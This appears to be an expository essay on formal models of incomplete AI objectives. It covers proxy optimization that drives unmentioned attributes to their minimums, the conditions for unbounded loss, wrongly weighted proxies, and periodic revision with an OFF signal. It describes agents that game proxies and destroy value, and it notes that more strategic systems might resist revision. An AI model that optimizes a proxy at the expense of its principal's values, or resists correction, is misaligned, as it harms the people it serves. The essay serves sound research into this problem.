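# Formal conditions under which updating an incomplete objective recovers lost value

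## The problem and the basic model

An AI system that pursues a goal needs an objective, usually a numerical score that it acts to increase. An incomplete objective covers only some of the things its user cares about. For instance, a video platform may score its recommendation system on watch time, while its managers also care about misinformation and addiction. Optimizing such a score strongly can worsen the outcomes it leaves out. One remedy is for the user to periodically add neglected items to the objective or change the weights between them. In some mathematical models, such revision provably recovers value under specific assumptions about the system, the user and their environment.

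Designers rely on objectives because programming behaviour directly is harder. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) points out that a program that steers a robot reliably through a cluttered room is too difficult to write by hand, since the vast majority of programs do nothing interesting when run on realistic sensor data. If designers instead state a goal and let an optimization algorithm find the actions, the behaviour is at least guaranteed to accomplish some objective. Hadfield-Menell compares the algorithm to a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. The goal corresponds to the code, so somebody still has to state the right goal.

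### Why objectives stay incomplete

Economists encountered this problem earlier, in relationships between people. In a principal–agent problem, one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), whose actions may not serve the principal's interests. For example, shareholders delegate to managers, and citizens to their representatives. Economists attribute much of the problem to gaps in information, and LaCroix (2026) lists three in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. The principal may not see what the agent does (moral hazard) or may not know the agent's abilities before hiring (adverse selection). Even a principal who has this information may be unable to prove it to a court (non-verifiability).

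With AI, the principal is the party whose utility counts and who sets and revises the objective. The agent is the system that changes the world to increase that objective. LaCroix notes that a human agent has their own interests, whereas an artificial agent has only the objective that people programmed into it. Any conflict of aims therefore comes from how the objective was specified.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares that specification to a contract. The ideal contract would align the agent perfectly with the principal by fixing the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists call this a complete contingent contract and consider it routinely impossible to write. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday, has gaps. The parties presumably did not mean to require delivery after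 a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the case. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and did not anticipate that the boat could score highly by circling around the targets without finishing the race. Other gaps exist because the parties to a contract decide to save the effort of working out terms for every circumstance. Some terms are useless because no court could check them at reasonable expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare these terms to rewards that no known learning technique can implement. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them as contract lawyers plan for gaps in contracts.

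Planned renegotiation is the form of contractual incompleteness most like revising an incomplete objective. The parties could write a fuller contract, but they expect to know more later, so they sign a partial one and renegotiate it then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to planned iteration on an AI system's rewards, where the designer also has to choose between specifying more now and waiting to learn. They say the open question is how risky it is to deploy a system before that learning has happened.

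When a principal wants to change a contract with a human agent, the agent has to agree, so the principal usually pays for the change, and the old contract sets the terms of the bargaining. An artificial agent that pursues its current objective without regard to future changes cannot hold out for payment, so the principal simply replaces the objective. Revision therefore seems to require no payment, although Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that more strategic systems might need to be "bought out" as people are.

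### Paying for the measured task

The idea of an incomplete objective descends from an economic model of workers with several duties. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills that standardized exams cover, and thought a fixed salary would do less damage.

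In the formal version a teacher divides effort between a measured task, number 1, and an unmeasured task, number 2. The principal pays a bonus for each unit of measured result. Apart from a discount for the risk that noisy measurement puts on the teacher, the best bonus rate is

B_1 − B_2 × (K_12 / K_22)

where B_1 and B_2 are the gains to the principal from a little more effort on each task, and K is the teacher's personal cost of effort. K_12 measures how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and K_22 how fast the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises with effort on that task itself. When the two tasks compete for the same hours, K_12 is positive and the best bonus shrinks. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the best bonus is negative, even though the principal wants the measured task done.

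In a starker example, also from Holmstrom and Milgrom, a homeowner hires a contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose courtesy and attention to detail are not. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the contractor puts no effort into the unmeasured side. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and does not mind how it is divided, and so can follow the homeowner's wishes and put some effort into each side. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor to put all the effort into punctuality, which makes the job worthless. The flat fee is therefore the best contract, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

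Hadfield-Menell treats an AI system with features missing from its objective as an extreme case of the same problem, in which performance on some tasks is completely unobserved. The economists' solution, a flat fee, transfers badly. It works for a contractor who will do a fair amount of work anyway and take instructions about it, but a system whose behaviour comes entirely from its score would have no direction if that score were flat. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a more modest lesson, that it can be right to weaken or omit an easily measured reward when important outcomes cannot be rewarded. For example, a self-driving car may need a smaller reward for speed if the much less reliable reward for cooperative driving is to have any effect. The principal's remaining options are to choose what the objective includes and to revise that choice later.

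### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize this choice in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world is a list of L real numbers, s = (s_1, …, s_L). Each number measures an attribute, a feature of the world the principal cares about, and attribute i cannot fall below a lower bound b_i. The true utility U(s) is the principal's valuation of the whole state. It is continuous and increases with each of the L attributes when the others are held fixed.

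Resources set the limit. A second function, C(s), measures what a state uses up. It too is continuous and rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the model, writes out the set of feasible states with the lower bounds included:

S = { s : C(s) ≤ 0 and s_i ≥ b_i for every i }

Once a state has exhausted the resources, so that C(s) = 0, no attribute can rise unless another one falls.

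The principal cannot change the world directly and has to work through the agent. For the same reasons that contracts are incomplete, the agent cannot be given a complete list of what matters to the principal. The agent instead receives a proxy, Ũ, which depends on only J of the L attributes, with J < L. The other L − J attributes, called the unmentioned attributes, still matter to the principal but do not affect Ũ.

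From an initial state s(0) the agent moves the world continuously. A rate function f(t) gives the direction and speed of the movement at time t, and the state at that time is

s(t) = s(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du

The whole path must stay within the feasible set. Given unlimited time, the agent brings the proxy arbitrarily close to its highest attainable value, or raises it indefinitely if there is no highest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell otherwise treat the agent as a black box, so the principal knows that the proxy will increase but not by which route. A guarantee is therefore useful only if it covers every route the assumptions allow, including the worst. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model revision by dividing time into rounds of fixed length. After each round, the principal may replace the proxy, keep it or switch the agent off.

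Much of the model's explanatory power comes from requiring U and C to rise with every attribute. A referee noted this in the published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, and complained that the paper had not explained the intuition. The intuition is that attributes compete for resources. If C did not depend on some attribute, lowering that attribute would free no resources for the agent to spend on its proxy. Because C rises with every attribute, the agent can lower any attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resources to increase its proxy score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes, had informally described the pattern that optimizing a function of only k of n variables will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. The shared budget in the model provides a mechanism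 for this.

The basic model covers only what Neth calls subset proxies, which omit some attributes, and it includes no uncertainty. It leaves out proxies that mention every attribute but weight them wrongly. It also leaves out proxies that track something the principal does not value but believes to be correlated with what they do value. A second NeurIPS referee doubted that a fixed list of numbers, reduced to a single score, can represent human preferences in general, since broad tasks tend to involve several objectives and only a partial ranking of outcomes. Neth sets aside the problem of weighing different values against each other, arguing that incomplete objectives cause trouble even where a correct way of making trade-offs exists. This is a reasonable way to isolate one source of loss, but theorems in this model assume that a difficult part of the practical problem is already solved.

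### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the overall well-being of the community (D). True utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100:

U(s) = s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D

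C(s) = s_A² + s_B² + s_C² + s_D² − 100 ≤ 0

(The letter C names both an attribute and the constraint; the constraint always appears as C(s).) The squares represent the users' finite attention and the finite space in the interface. Because of them, each further unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the one before. Raising an attribute from 2 to 3 uses 5 of the budget of 100, and raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13.

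All four lower bounds are 0 because the square of a negative number gets smaller as the number rises towards zero. Below zero, C(s) would therefore fall where the model requires it to rise.

The best feasible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20, because four numbers whose squares add up to a fixed total have their largest sum when they are equal. For the starting state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a chronological or random ranking, which gives high diversity and well-being. The state (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78), an illustration that does not come from the paper, fits that description. It uses almost the whole budget and has a utility of 17.56, which is 2.44 below the best.

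To describe how the start differs from the best state, one more definition is necessary. The sensitivity of attribute i is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

The numerator is the rate at which utility rises when attribute i alone rises, and the denominator is the rate at which resource use rises. Both are positive in the general theory. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell interpret the ratio as how much the human cares about an attribute in the current state, so it can change when the state changes. In the recommender, the principal gives all four attributes equal weight in every state, so the numerator is always 1. The denominator is 2s_i, which makes the sensitivity 1/(2s_i). An attribute that is already plentiful has a low sensitivity because increasing it further uses more resources, and the sensitivity grows without limit as an attribute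 approaches 0.

| Attribute | Value at the start | Sensitivity at the start | Value in the best state | Sensitivity in the best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ad revenue | 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.10 |
| B, engagement quality | 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.10 |
| C, content diversity | 6.78 | 0.07 | 5 | 0.10 |
| D, community well-being | 6.78 | 0.07 | 5 | 0.10 |

When sensitivities are unequal, shifting resources between attributes can make the principal better off. If the agent moves one unit of resource from D to A at the start, well-being falls by about 0.07, ad revenue rises by about 0.24, and the principal gains roughly 0.16. In the best state, the sensitivities are equal, so no further exchange helps. The same move there would lower D by 0.101 and raise A by 0.099, a tiny net loss.

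For their results on revision, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that U is concave and C is convex. In the recommender, this means that the marginal value of an attribute never increases as the attribute grows, and its marginal cost never decreases. Both conditions hold, and U is linear, which is the simplest concave case. The NeurIPS referee who complained about missing intuition had recommended linear utility and a convex feasible region for the whole paper, arguing that little insight would be lost.

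The designers in the example put A and B into the proxy. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality takes some effort to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. At the start this choice suits the principal, provided the agent wastes nothing, because A and B are also the attributes with the highest sensitivities. But if the proxy never changes, the agent will keep draining C and D after the exchange has stopped benefiting the principal. The principal can step in between rounds, but can never include all four attributes in one proxy and does not control the path the agent takes. Which assumptions let periodic revision raise the state's value from 17.56 towards 20?

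## How much value a fixed incomplete objective loses

Revision can only recover value that a fixed proxy would lose. The baseline is therefore a designer who gives the recommender the proxy A + B and never changes it. Suppose the agent raises ad revenue and engagement quality together, and takes the resources equally from diversity and well-being. If a is the common value of A and B, and the agent uses the whole budget, C and D each equal √(50 − a²), so

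U = 2a + 2√(50 − a²)

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.56 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.66 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.56 | 17.56 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the exchange raises the principal's utility, because A and B have the higher sensitivities. Utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. After that, each exchange lowers utility, and the losses accelerate as C and D run out. By the time A and B reach 6.78, utility is back at its starting value. The agent then adds another 0.58 to its score, which lowers the principal's utility by 3.42. The score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when utility starts to fall.

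This run passes through the best state only because the agent treats the attributes so evenly. If it used up all the well-being before drawing on diversity, utility would peak at 19.51 and then fall to 17.17. It would recover slightly, to 17.32, as the agent began to draw on the plentiful diversity, and then fall to 14.14, at the same final state as in this run.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the result for every pair of attributes in their version of the example and found an eventual net loss each time. With equal weights, both attributes in any pair end at 7.07, for a utility of 14.14. Utility ends at 10 if the proxy has one attribute and at 17.32 if it has three, which is slightly below the starting value of 17.56.

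A weaker agent that could move A and B to 5 but no further would have served this principal perfectly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model, where a fixed objective scores only outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent produces a catastrophe unless the designer supplies a prohibitive amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount, however, yields valuable outcomes.

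### Why unmentioned attributes end at their lower bounds

The zeros in the last row of the table follow from Theorem 1 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. For any continuous proxy that strictly increases with each of its J < L attributes, if the state converges to some point s\*, then s\*_k = b_k for every attribute k that the proxy omits.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the state converges to s\* but some unmentioned attribute k is still above its lower bound.

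1. Lower attribute k by a small amount ε, small enough to stay above b_k. The proxy does not depend on k, so the score stays the same.
2. Resource use strictly increases with every attribute, so lowering k brings C strictly below 0 and frees some resources.
3. C is continuous, so the agent can raise some mentioned attribute j by a small amount δ without exceeding the budget.
4. The proxy strictly increases with j, so the new state is feasible and has a higher score than s\*.

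So s\* does not maximize the proxy. But in the model, the agent must bring the score arbitrarily close to its highest attainable value, and since the proxy is continuous, a path that converges to s\* cannot do so. The assumption is therefore false, and every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound.

This argument does not use true utility, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers some proxies that merely correlate with what the principal values. Suppose the principal cares only about x but gives the agent y as a proxy because the two have tended to rise together. If x and y compete for the same resources, the agent will push x to its minimum, even though the two were correlated before optimization.

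For the same reason, Theorem 1 alone cannot establish that the principal loses anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the final state may be optimal. In a counterexample from Neth, two attributes share a budget x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. If both attributes have a lower bound of 0, the agent spends the whole budget on y and ends at (0, 5). This state is also best for the principal, because each unit of the budget adds twice as much utility when spent on y. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people target it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) similarly distinguishes a benign case, in which the proxy becomes uninformative under optimization but the goal still reaches its maximum.

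### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out such cases with a condition on the combination of U and C. For every number u, the set of states that are affordable and worth at least u to the principal,

{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u },

must be compact. In this setting, compact means closed and bounded: the set includes its own edges, and nobody can travel forever in any direction without leaving it. The lower bounds b_i play no part in the definition. Without them, the affordable region extends forever towards lower values of the attributes, and the region worth at least u extends forever towards higher ones. The condition concerns the overlap.

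A two-attribute world from Neth satisfies the condition. Its constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and true utility is x + y. The boundary of the feasible region curves outwards towards the upper right, and the states worth exactly u form a straight diagonal line that cuts off a bounded, lens-shaped piece of the region. Neither attribute can exceed 4.32, since 2^4.32 is about 20, so neither can be below −4.32 in a state worth at least 0. In the counterexample with x + y ≤ 5, both edges are straight lines with different slopes, so the overlap is a wedge that widens without limit towards the upper left. Trading x for y along the constraint's boundary therefore keeps increasing utility, from 20 at (−10, 15) to 110 at (−100, 105) and beyond.

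The theorem that uses this condition also needs a definition of cost. Optimization is *u-costly* if no path open to the agent lets the principal keep more than u. More exactly, if the proxy score converges to its highest attainable value, true utility must be at or below u in the limit. If the score only returns near that value again and again, utility must keep falling to u or lower, or arbitrarily close to it. Theorem 2 then states that

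{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u } is compact for every u

if and only if

for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on J < L attributes, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever b_k < B.

B is quantified last, so it can depend on u, the proxy and the attribute k, while the other lower bounds stay fixed. In Neth's world with the proxy x, the agent pushes y to its lower bound b and ends with a utility of b + log₂(20 − 2^b). Greater losses therefore require a lower b. For utility to be at most 4, b must be no higher than about −0.26, compared with about −4.32 for a utility of at most 0 and about −14.32 for at most −10.

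In any single world with fixed lower bounds, then, the loss is finite, because utility cannot fall below its value at the state where every attribute is at its minimum. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that optimization leaves the principal "arbitrarily worse off", the phrase is accurate for a series of worlds with lower and lower floors. (Neth restates the theorem for "some" unmentioned attribute, whereas the original covers every one.)

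Compactness implies loss because it guarantees a highest proxy score, M, among the states that are worth at least u and satisfy the resource constraint and the other lower bounds. From a state that scores M, the agent can lower attribute k slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, provided that b_k leaves room, which gives a feasible state that scores above M. Since the agent approaches the highest feasible score, it must eventually exceed M, and every feasible state that scores above M is worth less than u. Conversely, when the set is not compact for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a path that raises the proxy as far as possible while utility keeps returning to at least u.

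The recommender example illustrates only part of this, because its utility rises and then falls, but not without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but because the budget limits a sum of squares, pushing diversity below zero would use up budget. The agent would therefore stop at zero even if the lower bounds were negative, and utility would end at 14.14.

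One NeurIPS referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell thought Theorem 2 came close to a tautology: going arbitrarily far does unlimited harm unless there is a way to go arbitrarily far without it. This is a little harsh, since the theorem covers every proxy and every route. But it is true that most of the substance lies in deciding which worlds satisfy the compactness condition. Proposition 1 gives a sufficient condition with three parts:

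- The sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute grows, and tends to 0.
- U and C are additively separable, which means that each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece.
- Raising any attribute uses resources at a rate of at least η, for some fixed η > 0.

These conditions are enough because moving the state indefinitely in a straight line, in any direction, eventually takes it over budget or brings its utility below u. If no attribute falls, the minimum cost η ensures that the state eventually exceeds the budget, so some attributes must fall to free resources for the others. As the rising attributes grow, their sensitivities shrink towards 0. Past some point, taking a unit of resource from a falling attribute lowers utility by at least a, while using it to raise another attribute adds at most b, with b < a. The minimum cost also ensures that the amount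 of resource transferred keeps growing, and the loss grows with it.

According to the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, using the agent is worse than not using it when these requirements hold and the minimum values are sufficiently low. Separability is the most demanding requirement. It fails, for instance, if diverse content is worth more to a healthy community than to a hostile one, and the same NeurIPS referee called it an incredibly strong assumption. However, neither separability nor the minimum cost is necessary. In the world with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the cost of raising x approaches 0 as x falls, but the set is still compact. The counterexample with x + y ≤ 5 violates the requirement on sensitivities, which stay at 1 for x and 2 for y however much the agent moves.

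### When the loss is finite

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies do harm. It is too weak because Theorem 2 applies only if the lower bounds are low enough, which compactness doesn't guarantee. In a world with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, both lower bounds at 0, and the proxy x, the agent ends at about (4.25, 0), which is worth 4.25. A principal who started at (3, 3), worth 6, loses about 1.75, while one who started at (2, 2), worth 4, gains about 0.25. Compactness holds in both cases, but the lower bound on y limits how much value the agent can destroy.

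Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If utility never falls below some number m, every affordable state has utility of at least m, so the set in the definition is the whole affordable region, which has no lower limit. Neth gives an example that replaces x + y with 1 / (1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states as x + y does, so the best state and the agent's final state are unchanged, but compactness fails. Neth adds that unbounded utilities cause separate problems in decisions under uncertainty.

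This second objection does not reveal a fault in the theorem. A theorem about unlimited loss has to exclude bounded utilities, because utility can only become arbitrarily low if it has no minimum. But most principals would also want to know whether a proxy will leave them worse off by a limited amount, and testing for compactness does not answer that question.

Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, requires that at least one unmentioned attribute be above its lower bound in every feasible state that maximizes true utility. By Theorem 1, an agent whose path converges ends with all unmentioned attributes at their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it cannot end at the principal's optimum. The recommender satisfies this condition because diversity and well-being are both 5 in the best state.

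A fixed proxy can miss the optimum and still improve on the starting point, as it did for the principal who began at (2, 2). *Actual Balance* therefore requires that some unmentioned attribute k starts above its lower bound, and that the starting state is better than every feasible state in which k is at its lower bound. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that a fixed proxy eventually leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. Neth gives the example of an academic department that measures research success by the number of papers it publishes. Trading a little significance for many more papers might be worthwhile, but if the papers had no significance at all, no number of them would match what the department achieves now.

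The recommender satisfies Actual Balance by a narrow margin. If well-being is 0, the other three attributes can provide at most 17.32, compared with 17.56 at the start. If the designers had started from (1, 1, 7, 7), worth 16, the condition would fail, because a state with no well-being could be worth more than 16. Optimizing the proxy A + B would still end at a state worth 14.14, leaving them worse off. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for a loss but not necessary, since it compares the start with states that the agent may never reach.

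Both conditions depend less than compactness does on how utility is measured. Minimal Balance needs only the set of best states, and Actual Balance needs only a ranking, so both still hold after the change to the S-shaped function. Neither indicates how soon the harm begins. Neth stresses that Theorem 1 describes the long run, and that any claim about the speed of decline would require further assumptions about the agent's path.

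To measure the damage, Neth defines two quantities for the case where a single state s\* maximizes the proxy:

ideal proxy loss = max U(s) − U(s\*)

actual proxy loss = U(s(0)) − U(s\*)

Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the final state. Actual proxy loss is the value of the starting state minus the value of the final state. In the recommender, ideal proxy loss is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86 and actual proxy loss is 17.56 − 14.14 = 3.42. In Neth's own world, ideal proxy loss is about 2.40 from any starting point, while actual proxy loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2).

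If discovering the true utility function and maximizing it uses up less utility than the ideal proxy loss, doing so is better than optimizing the proxy forever. For the recommender's designers, complete knowledge of their own values would be worth up to 5.86. They might do better by changing the proxy or stopping when things get worse. Neth also considers these options, but both depend on what the principal can observe.

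### Complete lists with the wrong weights

So far, every loss has come from leaving attributes out, but Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a principal who lists every attribute can still lose value. They study *tradeoff proxies*, which strictly increase with every attribute the principal cares about but may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate. For example, if true utility is 2a + b, the proxy might be a + 2b.

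Cross and colleagues' result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. (Strictly, the frontier here includes points that feasible states only approach.) When the feasible set is bounded, there is a tradeoff proxy that eventually brings expected true utility to η or below, whatever the starting conditions and optimization method, if and only if some state on the frontier has true utility of η or less. One half of the proof resembles that of Theorem 1. A proxy that rewards every attribute cannot be maximized at a state where one attribute could rise without another falling, so the agent must end on the frontier. For the other half, they take an arbitrary frontier point and construct a continuous, strictly increasing function whose unique maximum over the feasible set is at that point. A proxy can therefore lead the agent to the frontier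 state that the principal values least.

The paper's example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but reduce the number of meals it can serve. Some proxies that increase with both quantities are still highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

In the recommender, the least valuable states on the frontier are those where a single attribute takes the whole budget, such as (10, 0, 0, 0), worth 10. A proxy that names all four attributes can therefore do worse than A + B, which names two and ends at 14.14. No exotic function is necessary. If the proxy is a weighted sum, the agent ends with the attributes in proportion to their weights, and the cost of a mistake is easy to calculate:

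| Weights on A, B, C, D | Final true utility | Ideal proxy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 18.90 | 1.10 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 17.32 | 2.68 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 12.81 | 7.19 |

Doubling the correct weight on ad revenue loses fairly little value. Tripling it loses exactly as much as omitting one attribute and weighting the other three correctly. At ten times the correct weight, the principal loses more than by omitting diversity and well-being and weighting A and B equally.

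A complete list provides some protection, because the agent ends on the frontier and so cannot end at (0, 0, 0, 0), the worst feasible state in the recommender. One point dominates another if it is at least as good in every attribute and better in at least one. Cross and colleagues find that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst outcome only if some feasible point neither dominates nor is dominated by any other feasible point. A rhombus with suitably placed corners has such points, but they consider these shapes unnatural.

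They also caution that they have shown only that bad tradeoff proxies exist. The chance that a designer or a training process produces one depends on a probability distribution over proxies, which their model does not include. The table suggests that small errors in the weights may be tolerable, at least in a world as symmetrical as the recommender's, but large errors are not. Adding attributes cannot correct large errors, so a principal who revises the objective needs to be able to change its weights as well as the attributes it includes.

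## Revising the objective around what matters most

A principal who can revise the objective doesn't have to let the recommender fall to 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision can guarantee the principal a gain, but only if the agent wastes nothing and the proxy includes the right attributes.

### What happens in a round

If each round lasts for a time δ, round T starts at time Tδ and has three steps:

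1. The principal looks at the whole history of the state so far and sends the agent either a proxy or the signal OFF.
2. After OFF, the agent stops moving. After a proxy, it picks a path along which the score rises (if it can rise at all) and would approach its highest attainable value, given unlimited time. If the proxy is the same as in the previous round, the agent stays on its old path.
3. The state follows this path until time (T + 1)δ, when the next round starts.

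If the principal sends the same proxy every time, the result is the same as with a fixed objective, so the earlier model is a special case of this one.

The agent is myopic, so in step 2 it plans as if the current proxy will last forever. It also always obeys OFF. Hadfield-Menell acknowledges that the protocol assumes an ability to stop the system and change its incentives at will, and does not derive that ability from anything about the agent.

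### An agent that may waste resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a worst-case standard called maxmin to determine how much a principal can be sure of gaining. The principal considers the worst path the agent could take under each strategy, then chooses the strategy whose worst path is least bad. Proposition 3 states that the best guaranteed gain is zero, which the principal gets by sending OFF in the first round and keeping what they already have.

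To prove this, take any proxy, a mentioned attribute j and an unmentioned attribute k that is above its lower bound. Suppose the agent changes them at the rates

f_j = ε and f_k = −1/ε

for some small positive ε, until k reaches its lower bound. The score rises because j rises and the proxy does not depend on k. The path is feasible because lowering k frees more resources than the tiny rise in j uses up. As ε shrinks, the principal's gain from j over the round tends to zero, while the loss from k does not. For a small enough ε the principal therefore ends the round worse off, and by then it is too late to react.

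In the recommender, the agent could raise ad revenue from 2 to 2.01 and cut community well-being from 6.78 to 0. Its score would rise by 0.01, but true utility would fall from 17.56 to 10.79. Almost half of the budget would go unused.

The principal loses value because the agent is free to destroy things the principal values without using the proceeds. Hadfield-Menell similarly concludes that if a system's only commitment is to produce proxy reward, the value it can guarantee to the principal is zero. A NeurIPS referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead took the proposition to be about speed, reasoning that an agent that can move arbitrarily far in one step is basically the same as one that nobody can interrupt. But a speed limit alone would not prevent the loss. If no attribute can change faster than some rate v, the agent can still choose f_j = ε and f_k = −v, and utility will fall from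 the first moment, so the limit only caps the loss in each round.

### The efficient agent

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising", and they exclude it by assuming that the agent is efficient. A state s is *efficiently reachable* from s(0) if it is feasible and there is no other feasible state s′ with

Ũ(s′) ≥ Ũ(s) and |s′_i − s_i(0)| ≤ |s_i − s_i(0)| for every attribute i,

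where the second inequality is strict for at least one attribute. In other words, the agent could not have scored as well while changing the world less. An efficient agent moves only through such states.

The wasteful move in the recommender fails this test. The starting state leaves about 0.06 of the budget of 100 unused, which is enough to raise ad revenue to 2.01 without lowering anything else. The state (2.01, 2, 6.78, 6.78) therefore has the same score as (2.01, 2, 6.78, 0) without reducing well-being.

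It follows from the definition that an efficient agent never raises an unmentioned attribute above its starting value and never uses fewer resources than at the start. Returning a raised attribute to its starting value would free resources and leave the score unchanged. If the agent used fewer resources than at the start, some attribute must have fallen, and the agent could have restored part of it without lowering the score. An efficient agent therefore spends any resources it frees by lowering unmentioned attributes on the mentioned ones.

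The model's cooperation assumption is efficiency, which is much weaker than sharing the principal's goals. An efficient agent will give up the last of the community's well-being for a tiny gain in ad revenue, as long as it actually gets that revenue. The recommender's run from 17.56 up to 20 and then down to 14.14 was efficient at every point, so efficiency alone does not make a fixed proxy safe.

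This assumption is still stronger than assuming that the agent raises its score. An agent that maximizes its proxy eventually uses all the available resources, but a single round may end long before that, and until then the score does not distinguish a wasteful state from a frugal one. The test also compares changes in all L attributes, including those that the agent's objective omits. An agent might pass the test by accident, for instance if destroying things takes effort, but its proxy does not reward it for passing.

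Hadfield-Menell later changed the definition to compare changes only in the unmentioned attributes, which matters even in the recommender example. Suppose the agent raises ad revenue from 2 to 4 and leaves engagement quality at 2. The original definition allows this, since any other way of reaching the same score would change engagement quality more. Under the later definition it is inefficient, because raising both attributes to 3 gives the same score but uses 18 units of the budget instead of 20, so the agent could have taken less from diversity and well-being.

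### Which attributes to mention

An efficient agent moves resources from the unmentioned attributes to the mentioned ones. The principal should therefore mention the attributes with the highest sensitivities, which are those where an extra unit of resource is worth most. Theorem 3 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell states this formally.

Let the proxy mention the J attributes with the strictly highest sensitivities at s(0), so that each of them has a higher sensitivity than every attribute left out. Let the score be the principal's true utility with the unmentioned attributes frozen at their current values:

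Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K(0))

Here s_J lists the mentioned attributes, and s_K(0) lists the current values of the unmentioned ones. Then there is a neighbourhood of s(0) in which every efficiently reachable state with a higher score also has a higher true utility.

The theorem assumes that U is concave, that C is convex, and that both functions are smooth enough for a quadratic term to bound the error of a linear approximation. Unlike the sufficient condition for unlimited loss, it does not require them to be additively separable.

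The proof compares what the mentioned attributes gain with what the others lose. Let Δ_i be the change in attribute i, c_i the rate at which it uses resources at the start (∂C/∂s_i), and σ_i its sensitivity at the start. Then c_iΔ_i is approximately the amount of resource the agent moves into attribute i, and σ_i c_iΔ_i is approximately the effect on utility. Let r be the largest change in any attribute.

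1. Because the sensitivities of the mentioned attributes are strictly higher, some number α lies between the two groups with a margin γ on either side. Every mentioned attribute has σ_j > α + γ, and every unmentioned one has σ_k < α − γ.
2. An efficient agent does not use fewer resources than at the start. Up to an error of at most A₁r², for some constant A₁, the mentioned attributes therefore receive at least as much as the unmentioned ones give up.
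3. The change in true utility is the sum of σ_i c_iΔ_i over all attributes, up to an error of at most A₂r². Each unit of resource that arrives at a mentioned attribute adds at least α + γ, and each unit that leaves an unmentioned attribute costs at most α − γ.
4. Combining these gives

U(s) − U(s(0)) ≥ 2γ × Σ c_jΔ_j − (A₁(α − γ) + A₂) × r²

where the sum covers the mentioned attributes.

The first term is the gain from moving resources to where the principal values them more, and it shrinks in proportion to the size of the move. The second is the worst possible error, and it shrinks with the square. Halving the move halves the gain but quarters the error, so for small enough moves the gain is larger. (The paper uses δ for the margin as well as for the length of a round; γ avoids the clash.)

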